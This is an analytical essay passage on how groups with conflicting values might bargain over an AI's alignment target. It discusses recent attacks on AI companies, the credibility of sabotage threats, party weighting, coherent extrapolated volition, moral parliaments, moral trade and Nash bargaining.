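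A loose movement has fewer resources and less to lose, since it may have no bank account and no leaders for a court to punish. Recent attacks on AI companies and their facilities seem to have come mostly from such movements. On 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The bomb set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that he then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

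Police found him carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". It listed the names and addresses of AI companies' executives, board members and investors, according to Business Standard's *Texas man charged with attempted murder in attack on Sam Altman's home*. If the prosecutors are right, he feared that alignment would fail, or that nobody could make it succeed, and wasn't trying to make it fail.

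In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters had damaged an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. Wilkins connected the attack with growing anxiety about an AI catastrophe. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials in the United States and arrests of residents at public meetings. Those who made the threats may only have wanted to keep a noisy data centre out of their neighbourhood.

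An attacker's choice of target does not always reveal a motive. Prosecutors in Arizona accuse a 23-year-old man of bombing an electrical substation that served a nearby data centre, according to Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). The explosion injured him and caused nearly $148,000 in damage. The substation's connection to a data centre doesn't by itself show that the bomber had a grievance about AI.

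None of these attacks aimed to make an AI's alignment go wrong. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attempt would be hard to discover and a company might keep quiet about a failed one. The attacks show that some people will break the law to oppose AI. A burnt gate barely slows a company, but repeated threats might drive away staff or persuade officials to refuse permits. They might equally turn the public against the movement and prompt companies to protect themselves better against other attackers.

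### When a threat is believable

An excluded group might threaten to damage an AI project unless it gets a larger share of influence over the AI. The developer then has to judge whether the group would still want to carry out the threat after a refusal.

Suppose a group values AI aligned with other groups' values at 0.2, on the scale where an empty world is worth 0. It threatens to ruin alignment and let everyone die unless the developer meets its demand. If the developer refuses, the group gets 0.2 by backing down and 0 by carrying out the threat, so it does better by backing down. A developer who knows this can ignore the threat.

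A threat to delay the project is easier to believe. If the group values a long delay at 0.4 and can cause one easily and reliably, it would rather carry out the threat than accept an outcome it values at 0.2. Even with a 25% risk of killing everyone, the attempt would still be worth 0.3 to the group. Backing down would be just as good only if the risk reached 50%. A developer therefore can't dismiss a threat merely because carrying it out could kill the group too.

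Whether a group would carry out its threat also depends on how it expects the other side to respond. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, their threat to disrupt an American project could be a bluff, even if they had the power to disrupt it and strongly wanted to stop it.

A group can make a threat more believable by making it hard or impossible for itself to back down. If two drivers are speeding towards each other and one visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. A state might try something similar by announcing publicly that it will disable any project that crosses a certain line, so that doing nothing would humiliate it. But the developer's government can do the same. Wildeford and Delaney describe one option in which the United States commits itself in advance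 to massive retaliation against any attack on its AI. If both sides commit themselves this way, neither can back down to avoid a conflict.

Secret sabotage is particularly hard to use as a threat. To convince the developer, the group must reveal something about what it can do, and the developer can then look for it. If the group reveals nothing, the sabotage is more likely to succeed, but the group can't use it to bargain.

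Sincere conviction can make even a suicidal threat believable. If a group regards AI aligned with others as worse than an empty world, it isn't bluffing when it says it would rather see everyone die. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed a similar attitude to living under communism. Prison also deters people less when they think everything they care about is at stake. But anyone who wants a larger share has a reason to pretend to feel this way, which makes such threats hard for a developer to judge. Crimes that involve great personal sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than words. The document that police found on the suspect in the Altman attack reportedly said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to set an example and show that he was "fully sincere".

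Taken at face value, the document also shows that a bargain might have achieved little in his case. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for a larger share of the future. He might have responded to proof that AI was safe or to a halt in its development, but probably not to a better alignment target.

A leader's warning that her supporters may turn violent is more believable if she has little control over them. She doesn't have to want violence, and may be unable to prevent it. For the same reason, she can't reliably promise that they will stop if the developer meets her demands. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said that the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, and the group condemned the attack. It isn't clear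 that any deal with PauseAI's leaders would have prevented it. A developer who meets such a movement's demands may still face the same danger afterwards, whether or not doing so encourages other groups to make threats.

### Could an unfair settlement start a fight?

Excluded groups may react even if nobody threatened to in advance. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work in progress, considers what might happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it effectively governed the world. Countries outside the project would then be more likely to steal model weights, neglect safety in order to catch up, or launch strikes. Forethought therefore recommends giving these countries major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty later, but it is more reluctant to give authoritarian countries a formal say in running the project.

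Neglecting safety may be the most dangerous of these reactions for alignment. If a country rushes its own AI into use and loses control of it, the result for the rest of the world could be as bad as successful sabotage of the leading project, even if the country sincerely wanted its AI to be aligned.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, similarly blame a dangerous race on the expectation that whoever builds AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

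Some people who write about alignment go further and find it implausible that AI could successfully represent human values but do so very unequally, because the losers would panic, race and probably destroy the future for everyone. Critics reply that nobody has given even a moderately rigorous argument that a race would end this way. Mazarr also gives a reason to expect less panic. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment will decide who rules. If he is right, countries that fall behind will have time to respond without violence. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they make their societies more resilient to attacks and accidents.

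The stronger conclusion seems overstated, but the milder one is hard to dismiss. A nuclear power that expects to be permanently subjugated has the motive and the means to resist. But the argument gives no reason to include groups without such means. A small religious community with no army, laboratory or well-placed sympathiser could be given nothing without causing a race or war.

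## Who counts as a party to the bargain, and who speaks for it?

A bargain meant only to prevent sabotage could leave out everyone who can't commit it. Most people would find that unjust, and a developer may not know in advance who can. So the bargain's designers need another way to decide who takes part, how much weight each party has, and who negotiates for each party.

### Individuals, groups, states or clusters

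The parties could be individuals, organised groups, states, or clusters of people who give similar answers in surveys about values. The choice of parties can change the outcome of the bargain even when nobody's values change.

Suppose five religious movements of equal size each have one seat on a council that chooses an AI's alignment target, so each has 20% of the votes. One movement then splits into a northern and a southern branch, which disagree about hymns but want the same things from the AI. Together the branches have two of the six seats, or 33% of the votes. Each of the other movements drops to 17% without losing members, which gives it a reason to split too. If each member had one vote instead, splitting would not change any movement's share of the votes.

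Under other rules, a group loses by splitting. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a person who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and 10% sure of egoism, the view that people should serve only their own interests. If her 90% is spread evenly over ten versions of utilitarianism and she always follows the single theory she finds most likely, she will follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. Ten similar movements would lose in the same way in an election that gave everything to the largest group.

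Counting individuals avoids both problems, but eight billion people can't all negotiate with each other. States can, and some have the means to disrupt an AI project. But one seat per state would give Tuvalu as much say as India, and a government may not speak for the citizens it persecutes. Organised groups leave out everyone who never joined one. Clusters would include those people and come closest to value factions, but a cluster has no leader who can sign an agreement, and somebody has to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins.

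### Do people's values form clusters?

The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, suggests that people's values differ mainly along two scales. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones that emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to concern with individual autonomy. A person can fall anywhere on either scale, so the scales alone don't divide humanity into distinct groups.

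In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used these scales to study what people want from AI. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the best of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared one balanced answer and two that leaned towards opposite values. The fourth was an AI model's ordinary answer.

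The participants' scores formed a single peak near the middle, so any border between clusters would separate many people with very similar scores. Still, in each of the five countries, a substantial number of people fell clearly into each of the four possible combinations, such as traditional and security-minded. Treating each state as one party would therefore ignore most of the disagreement.

The single peak is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Only about 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two scales, and someone who chose at random would also score near the middle. People who like the same travel advice may disagree bitterly about abortion. A faction of one person in a thousand, which could include a few capable saboteurs, would be only about 15 people in the survey.

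Researchers can also miss a faction because they never offer it an answer it likes. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 leading AI models and found that their English answers leaned towards secular values and autonomy, matching only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers collected four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. They used that method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries.

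For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They let participants choose their own subjects but encouraged them to raise their values or controversial topics. Age, gender, religion, ethnicity and region of birth partly predicted what people discussed. But people from very different backgrounds often asked the same question, such as whether God exists, and could still prefer different answers. The participants all spoke English and did online surveys for money, so they probably included few people from factions that distrust technology or outsiders.

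### How much weight should each party have?

People who agree on the parties can still disagree about how much weight each should get. They might disagree, for example, about a hypothetical faith with 80 million followers, little money, and no members in the AI industry. It was once much bigger, and its followers have large families.

| What the weights depend on | The faith's position | Its share |
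|---|---|---|
| Living people | 80 million of 8 billion | 1% |
| Present power, measured by wealth | A fifth of a percent of all wealth | 0.2% |
| Contribution to the AI project | None | 0% |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 5.5 billion of 110 billion | 5% |
| People born in the next century | 300 million of 10 billion | 3% |

The reader who questioned equal weights in a comment on Arbital imagines a different person defending each of several rules for setting the weights. Carol is rich and wants weights to follow present influence, while Evelyn has many children and wants to count future generations. Each can make a moral argument for her rule, but the others will notice that she would benefit from it.

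Weighting parties by their current power would probably do the most to prevent sabotage, because those who could do the most damage would get the most from the bargain. But it would also reward power that people had stolen or inherited, and encourage everyone to gain more before the weights are set.

Contribution is hard to measure. Arbital suggests some mix of what a person achieved, what she could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much she did out of all she could have done. The last measure would favour a volunteer who gave up her career over a billionaire who gave 1% of his fortune. Arbital's proposal uses these weights only for the contributors' yes-or-no vote on the result, and this limit benefits the faith in the table.

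If everyone who has ever lived counted, the living would make up less than a tenth of the total. Counting future people is also difficult, because the AI's target will affect who is born. A faction that won the first decision could fill the future with people who agreed with it and then claim their votes.

### Who CEV leaves out

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives equal weight to all living humans and none to anyone else. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, people who think animals should have a say could be mistaken. Second, if people would reach that conclusion on reflection, CEV would act on it anyway. Third, an animal's extrapolated wishes might be terrible, such as a wish to rule over other suffering animals.

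These two reasons would equally allow the builders to count only themselves, since including the rest of humanity could also be a mistake and other people's extrapolated wishes might also be terrible. The case for excluding animals but not other people therefore depends mostly on the third reason, that animals aren't sponsoring the project, permitting it, or getting angry with the people who run it. Anyone who cares about animals can use their influence over CEV to protect them. According to Arbital, even a small minority should succeed if it feels strongly, because most people would gain little from hurting animals.

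The dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard in Arbital's example, can't obstruct the project either. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can still take his wishes into account if most living people would want it to.

Infants and tribes who have never heard of AI are just as powerless, yet CEV includes them. Arbital justifies this partly on grounds of decency, because ignoring the powerless seems more callous when they are alive, and because they will have to live in the resulting future. Their relatives might also take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple criterion.

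Someone who is counted could still lose influence later. Suppose 90% of people, even after reflection, would happily keep artificial beings as slaves, and the contributors reject the result. Arbital's proposal is to run CEV again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. The argument is that people who think it acceptable to overrule others have no grounds to complain about being overruled.

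*Moral Alignment*, an online essay in favour of aligning AI with all sentient beings, prompted a dispute among readers about whether only humans should be a source of values. One reader objects that this limit doesn't seem "quite just". If three-quarters of some future society were non-human beings that think and feel, this reader argues, the AI in charge should consider them directly, whether or not humans cared about them. Another reader replies that inclusion is "a question of power" and of whom the builders need to coordinate with. Those people may already care about animals.

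The reply explains why builders would include people who can obstruct them, but it doesn't show that anyone else deserves to be left out, because the ability to protest depends on strength and circumstance. Eighteenth-century slaveholders could have used the same reasoning to exclude the people they enslaved, arguing that some slaveholders would surely look after enslaved people's interests.

Equal weights are also harder to defend once power is taken into account. In the same discussion, a critic argues that a CEV reached by bargaining would drastically over-represent powerful people, such as heads of state and the employees of AI companies. The critic knows of no bargain that gave equal weight to everyone in the world, and expects a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to settle on shares that suit them. A defender repeats Arbital's point that equal weights are the easiest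 rule to agree on, and adds that they are easy to check and that any reasonable rule is enormously better than a fight over world domination. Weaker parties might also unite behind equal weights, but they would struggle to do so if vegans held out for votes for animals and ancestor worshippers for votes for the dead.

The critic is probably right about what would happen if each party used the power it had. Equal weights could still win if enough weaker parties insisted on them together, or if the powerful feared a fight more than they wanted a larger share. But supporters of CEV need a reason to exclude animals for lacking power while holding a president to an equal share because that is fair. Simplicity is one reason, though presidents may prefer "one share per state", which is also a simple rule.

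### A parliament of moral views

Someone has to negotiate for each party. One well-known model was designed for a different problem, how a single person should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggests that she imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does what they decide.

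When a theory has few delegates, they can give way on most issues in return for support on the one they consider vital. In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness. She might donate part of her income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. Bostrom prevents this by having the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten delegates who vote for something the others hate would give it a 10% chance, so the other 90 have a reason to offer them a compromise. But once the votes are in, the parliament takes the option with the most votes.

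Newberry and Ord try this out on a woman called Kira, who is choosing her dinner. Of her 100 delegates:

- 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most.
- 30 also care about pigs, but not clams, and want linguine with clams.
- 10 care about all animals and want lentil curry.
- 20 believe that eating pork is always wrong and would accept either of the other dishes.

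They think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly objects to it, whereas 60 object to the pie and 10 to the clams. This is an informal judgement, because the model doesn't specify exactly how delegates bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply formal bargaining theory to the same problem.

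Real groups would be harder to handle than Kira's delegates. The lottery protects minorities without any drawback only because the delegates don't know that it will never take place, and Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would eventually find out. Human parties would need some other protection for minorities or a real lottery, which a cruel group might win outright. Newberry and Ord can also assume that imaginary delegates don't misrepresent their preferences.

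The two cases also differ morally. Barrett and Schmidt (2021), in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, contrast theories about what an uncertain individual should do with public reason liberalism, which permits a state to act only if it can justify the action to all reasonable people. Kira wrongs nobody by outvoting a theory she half believes, but a council that outvotes a religious minority has to justify its decision to that minority.

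Some bargains also need someone to enforce them, as well as a place to negotiate. Two delegations can trade votes on the same day without much trust, but a loan or a bet is settled later, when the side that owes may no longer want to pay. Suppose a charity's anti-poverty department lends its budget to the department for preventing catastrophes, which promises to repay it in twenty years. When the loan is due, a new pandemic is spreading, and the borrowers believe that stopping it matters more than keeping their word. A director in charge of both departments could make them repay the loan, but two independent charities might have nobody with that power.

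The anti-poverty department could lose by lending to the catastrophe department even if the loan were repaid. If the catastrophe department used the money to win supporters, and the charity then divided its budget by how many supporters each department had, the loan would have helped to shrink the anti-poverty department's share. A parliament whose members lend each other influence therefore needs rules about when it will reallocate seats.

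### When a delegate gets the group wrong

A leader can win something the members don't want. Suppose a bishop secures money for cathedrals, while most of his church's members want a guarantee that AI will never teach their children. The developer believes it has satisfied the group, but the parents have as much reason to resist as before. Minorities within a group can fare even worse, since a leader chosen by 60% of a movement may give nothing to the other 40%.

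Kirk and colleagues measured a mild version of this problem. They repeatedly drew small groups from their American and British participants, let each group choose its favourite AI model by average rating, and checked how well the choice suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose badly. In the American sample, all-male groups tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size.

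When 100 white Americans chose the model, the population as a whole did slightly better than when 100 representative Americans chose it, but non-white participants did worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this. The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American's first choice when competing with up to three others, so no group of delegates could have picked one model that satisfied everyone. The stakes were low because a participant could close the chatbot, but a council choosing an alignment target could also overlook a group left worse off.

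People may also hide what they value. An atheist in a devout village may tell a pollster that she believes in God, and her neighbours' delegate will then speak for her. If many people do this, a large faction can have no seats. Promising secrecy might help, but the people with the most to fear have the least reason to believe it. People whose values most others would find disgusting may also hide them, and might prefer to stay uncounted even if speaking up would win them a share.

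Even honest answers about what people value can mislead. Before talking to any model, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and reflecting their own values. These ratings only weakly matched the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. The task's design may explain part of the gap, but a delegate who relied on the ratings would have argued for the wrong things.

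Finally, people change their minds. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI and tell it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. If they had built CEV instead and looked at the result first, they might have been horrified to find no such deaths, even though the result came from what they themselves would want after reflection. Letting them cancel it would have defeated the purpose of CEV, but forbidding them to look could have hidden a fatal mistake. One compromise Arbital considers is to let a single person inspect the result and answer only yes or no.

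A delegate has the same difficulty deciding whether to speak for what the group wants now or for what it would want if it knew more. Suppose a religious community suspects that an AI would extrapolate its members into unbelievers. CEV would give them equal weight, but by their present standards that weight would be worthless. Telling them that their wiser selves would be content is unlikely to help, since they would regard those selves as having lost their faith. Today's believers will decide whether to support the project, so a bargain meant to win their support has to offer them something they value now.

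## How can groups with opposed values both gain from a deal?

People who disagree about morality can still make deals, because something that matters a great deal to one may be easy for the other to do. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally, though he enjoys many vegetarian dishes. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty.

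Victoria used to give about $100 a year to charities for the poor and would not have given 1% of her income for their sake alone, but the deal roughly doubles what she does for animals. Paul raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor by putting up with a little inconvenience. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

Ord calls this *moral trade*, meaning any trade that depends on a difference between the parties' moral views. In a pure moral trade, each side thinks the result is morally better. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because the stranger would gain only money.

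Pure trades may work better than cash offers with groups that hold some things sacred. According to *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, but they are more willing to give up one sacred value in exchange for another. For example, a church that objects to artificial minds might take offense at a cash offer but agree to a deal in return for a promise that no AI will ever teach its children.

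Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the gifts would cancel out, they send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still make sense if they disagree about some facts. Suppose each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then expects the two donations to have the same net effect as $500 for their own side, so they should still make the deal if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. But if they cared only about gun control, they would have no reason to make it.

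### Would they have done it anyway?

Victoria needs to trust Paul in two ways. The first, which Ord calls *factual trust*, is confidence that he has really given up meat. This is harder to establish than in ordinary trade, because Paul eats many of his meals out of her sight and the deal may last for years. The friends could check on each other, or deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, but a promise about what a powerful AI will do is much harder to enforce.

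*Counterfactual trust* is her confidence that Paul wouldn't have given up meat without the deal. He may not know himself whether he would have, and it gets harder to tell the longer the deal lasts. A contract can't establish what he would have done without it. Shoppers rarely have this problem, because nobody expects a greengrocer to give vegetables away.

The problem would be severe if a developer offered groups a share of influence in return for a promise never to commit sabotage. Most groups would never have tried it, so the developer would mostly be giving up influence for restraint it already had. Ord also warns that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. The developer's offer might likewise encourage groups to prepare for sabotage as a threat. Both risks would be smaller if the developer asked for help that groups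 don't already give, such as lending it engineers or supporting the laws it needs.

Strangers have tried moral trade with mixed success. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader, a minor candidate, could vote for Al Gore in a closely contested state, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader, who needed 5% of the vote to qualify for federal funding. Thousands of people could post offers on such sites, though nobody could check a stranger's ballot. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to Republicans against donations to Democrats and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of legal doubts. Tomasik suggests other reasons why opposed campaigns don't cancel out their donations. Each may overrate its own effectiveness, and people may give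 partly to show which side they are on.

### Why compromise can beat an even fight

Tomasik applies the idea to a race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner decides everything. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so each has an expected value of 50.

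The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals. If the ecologists think this is about 60% as good as winning, each side gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

The numbers are invented, but the reason for the gain is more general. Each side can give up what matters least to it and keep what matters most. On a graph with one side's value on each axis, the expected results of fighting lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). The best available compromises form a *frontier*, where neither side can do better unless the other does worse. If the frontier bulges beyond the line, some compromise is better for both sides than fighting. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve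 on which the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100 when the welfarists get *w*. If the welfarists get 50, the ecologists get 75, and an equal split gives each side about 62.

The frontier need not bulge outward. Suppose two equally strong groups can either divide all resources in half or fight for the whole, and each cares only about its own share *s*:

| How a group's value grows with its share | Value of a certain half | Expected value of an even fight |
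|---|---|---|
| More and more slowly (100√*s*) | 71 | 50 |
| In proportion (100*s*) | 50 | 50 |
| Faster and faster (100*s*²) | 25 | 50 |

Someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size is in the last row and would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. A group that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples are in the middle row, since neither would prefer a certain half of the universe to a 50% chance of all of it.

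Those two groups could still gain from a deal if fighting lowered what each could expect to get. If their race had a 10% chance of ending in a misaligned AI that made neither paperclips nor staples, each would expect only 45 from it, so a guaranteed half would be better. Groups with exactly opposite values don't have even this reason to compromise. If one group wants only that humanity survives and the other wants only that it dies out, anything that pleases one, including a catastrophe, displeases the other just as much, so neither can make an offer that the other would accept.

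The gain in the table's first row comes from replacing a gamble with certainty. A group whose share is already secure needs another reason to trade. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives an example. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's values are linear, so she gains one point for every unit either of them spends on her aims. Bob's returns diminish, and *r* units spent on his aims bring him √(2*r*) points. The formula applies separately to each person's spending, as if Alice and Bob owned different planets and Bob wanted some forest on both.

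If Alice and Bob each spend everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 points and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. If Alice instead spends 2 units on Bob's forests and Bob spends 3 units on Alice's aims, she gets 8 + 3 = 11 points and he gets √7 + √2, or about 4.1. Bob gains because the first forests on Alice's planet are worth far more to him than the last ones on his own.

The *marginal rate of substitution* here is how much value Alice must lose for Bob to gain a little more. In general, as long as this rate differs between the two planets, both people can gain by producing more for Bob where it is low and more for Alice where it is high. Once each planet devotes 2 units to Bob, the rates are equal and no further swap would help both.

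### What would be left to trade?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a much larger deal of this kind. Suppose most people have common-sense values, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could shape the Milky Way as it liked, while the utilitarians shaped all the other galaxies within reach. Although the majority would give up nearly all the galaxies, it would lose very little that it wanted, so each group would get a future close to the best it could have had.

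Groups could still want different resources, and so have reason to trade, even if advanced AI removes some other reasons. Investors, for example, often trade because their expectations differ, and superintelligent advisers might bring those expectations closer together. In one of Tomasik's examples of different needs, one side needs planets for their iron and carbon while the other needs stars for energy. Forethought adds that some groups may care especially about our own solar system, or want resources soon for people who are already alive. Others may be happy to wait, or to accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

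Two groups can also benefit from the same resources. For example, one may care only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom. If they divide the resources equally, each gets half of what it could have had, but a society of people who are both blissful and wise might satisfy both groups almost completely. Forethought calls such a society a *hybrid good*.

Hybrid goods may be much rarer when both views are linear. Each group then wants whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, and even a small change to suit the other group could lose most of that value. For example, if one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, the most blissful possible mind might have no capacity for wisdom.

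Groups with similar values can have especially little to offer each other. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, so no act of worship can satisfy both. Each would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than from one with the other, perhaps by building temples on land she doesn't want to preserve.

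The galactic division would also work less well if more people came to hold linear values, which Forethought thinks plausible. People might come to such values by reflecting with the help of superintelligent advisers. Great wealth might also lead people to them, because those who have met their modest wishes are left with the ones that are hardest to satisfy. Someone who would be content with one galaxy today might want a second once she had it. Nobody can test this yet, but if it is right, the outcome of a deal could depend heavily on when the groups make it.

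Political rules can prevent trade too. If a majority can ban anything it doesn't value, a minority may lose what it cares about most before it can bargain. Forethought also worries that threats between groups could destroy much of the value that trade would create.

### Goods that many people value a little

Even a perfect hybrid good offers limited gains when only two linear groups share it. In its later essay on moral public goods, Forethought points out that if each group owns one galaxy, they can at best make both galaxies almost ideal for both groups, which roughly doubles what each had. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values.

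Much larger gains are possible if people with different private aims also share a weaker wish for a *moral public good*, which is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations. If they all agreed to create happy civilisations, each would get a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, so she would be a thousand times better off than if they had all chosen simulations.

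If just a hundred people each owned a galaxy, the same agreement would leave them with a tenth of the value they started with, and they would refuse it. Forethought therefore argues that spreading power widely increases the possible gains from trade, provided people can coordinate.

Coordination is difficult even with a binding contract. Forethought models one in which 100 million people may each pledge a dollar, and nobody pays unless 90% of them sign. Even if success is worth $900 to each person, the contract has only a 0.001% chance of going through, because people hope that enough others will sign without them. Forethought therefore prefers a government that can tax everyone. A reader of Christiano's post *moral public goods* argues that if donors really valued a world without extreme poverty for its own sake, they would try harder to coordinate. The temptation to let others pay may explain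 part of why they don't, but not necessarily all of it.

Forethought acknowledges that taxation might also force a minority to pay for things it doesn't value while its own causes go unfunded, and that people could coordinate on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. Spreading power among a million people does little for an excluded group if none of them shares its values.

The result also depends on people's preferences. If they spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on common goods whatever the price, coordination won't increase that spending. If their private wishes can be fully satisfied but they can't coordinate, spreading resources widely may reduce spending on common goods, because one ruler's private wishes would take fewer resources to satisfy than those of a million separate owners.

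### Which groups have the most to offer each other?

The best partners are probably a satiable group and a linear group that care about different things. A religious community might want its holy places, schools and families left alone, while utilitarians want distant galaxies. The community could give up a small chance of controlling everything in return for near certainty of the little it needs. Two satiable groups could do just as well, unless they want the same thing. If two faiths both insist on sole control of one hill, extra resources elsewhere won't resolve the conflict.

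Linear groups have something to trade if they need different materials or share a weaker wish that many others also hold. Those with exactly opposite values have nothing to offer each other. If two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes, they can gain little beyond avoiding the losses from a fight, though that may still matter a lot if the fight could end in a misaligned AI that both would hate.

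A group that would be easy to satisfy may still have little to trade. It may have no resources or expertise that others want. It may also have no realistic chance of winning power, and so no such chance to give up in a deal. Trade would not protect such a group, so it would have to depend on others' generosity or sense of fairness.

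## What would a Nash-bargaining target give each group?

Two groups may prefer many compromises to a fight and still disagree about which one to adopt. The best-known formula for choosing one comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). If an AI used such a formula as its alignment target, how well each group did would depend on how the formula treated that group's values.

Nash imagines two people who can both gain by cooperating. Each has a utility function that values a gamble at the average of its possible results. What each person gets if they fail to agree is the *disagreement point*, and Nash counts gains from there. He requires four things of a solution:

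- No available outcome is better for both people (*efficiency*).
- If the two are in exactly the same position, they gain equally (*symmetry*).
- If they lose some options they wouldn't have chosen anyway, their choice stays the same (*independence*).
- Doubling all of one person's numbers changes nothing, because the units of utility are arbitrary (*scale*).

Only one rule does all this. If the disagreement point is worth *d*₁ to one person and *d*₂ to the other, they should choose the outcome with the highest value of

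(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Nash proves this by choosing units in which the outcome with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available outcome can then give gains that add up to more than 2, because some gamble between that outcome and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. He then considers a larger, symmetrical set of options that includes all the real ones and in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. Symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set, and independence makes it the solution for the real options too.

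In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Each person's gain is measured in separate units, so Bill doesn't necessarily benefit more than Jack. An AI using the formula wouldn't have to compare a Catholic's joy with a Marxist's, but it also couldn't give someone more because she needed it more.

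With more than two parties, the AI would multiply all their gains together. If the parties are groups of different sizes, it can include each group's gain in the product once for every member. Two groups with linear values, one with 80 members and one with 20, would then get 80% and 20% of a resource if neither would get anything without a deal. A movement would gain nothing by splitting into two branches with the same values, unlike on the council, where each movement has one seat.

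### Dividing one resource

Suppose a linear group and a satiable group divide a resource. The linear group gets a share *x* and values it at *x*. The satiable group gets the rest and values it at √(1 − *x*). If neither would get anything without a deal, the AI maximises *x*√(1 − *x*), which gives the linear group two thirds and the satiable group one third.

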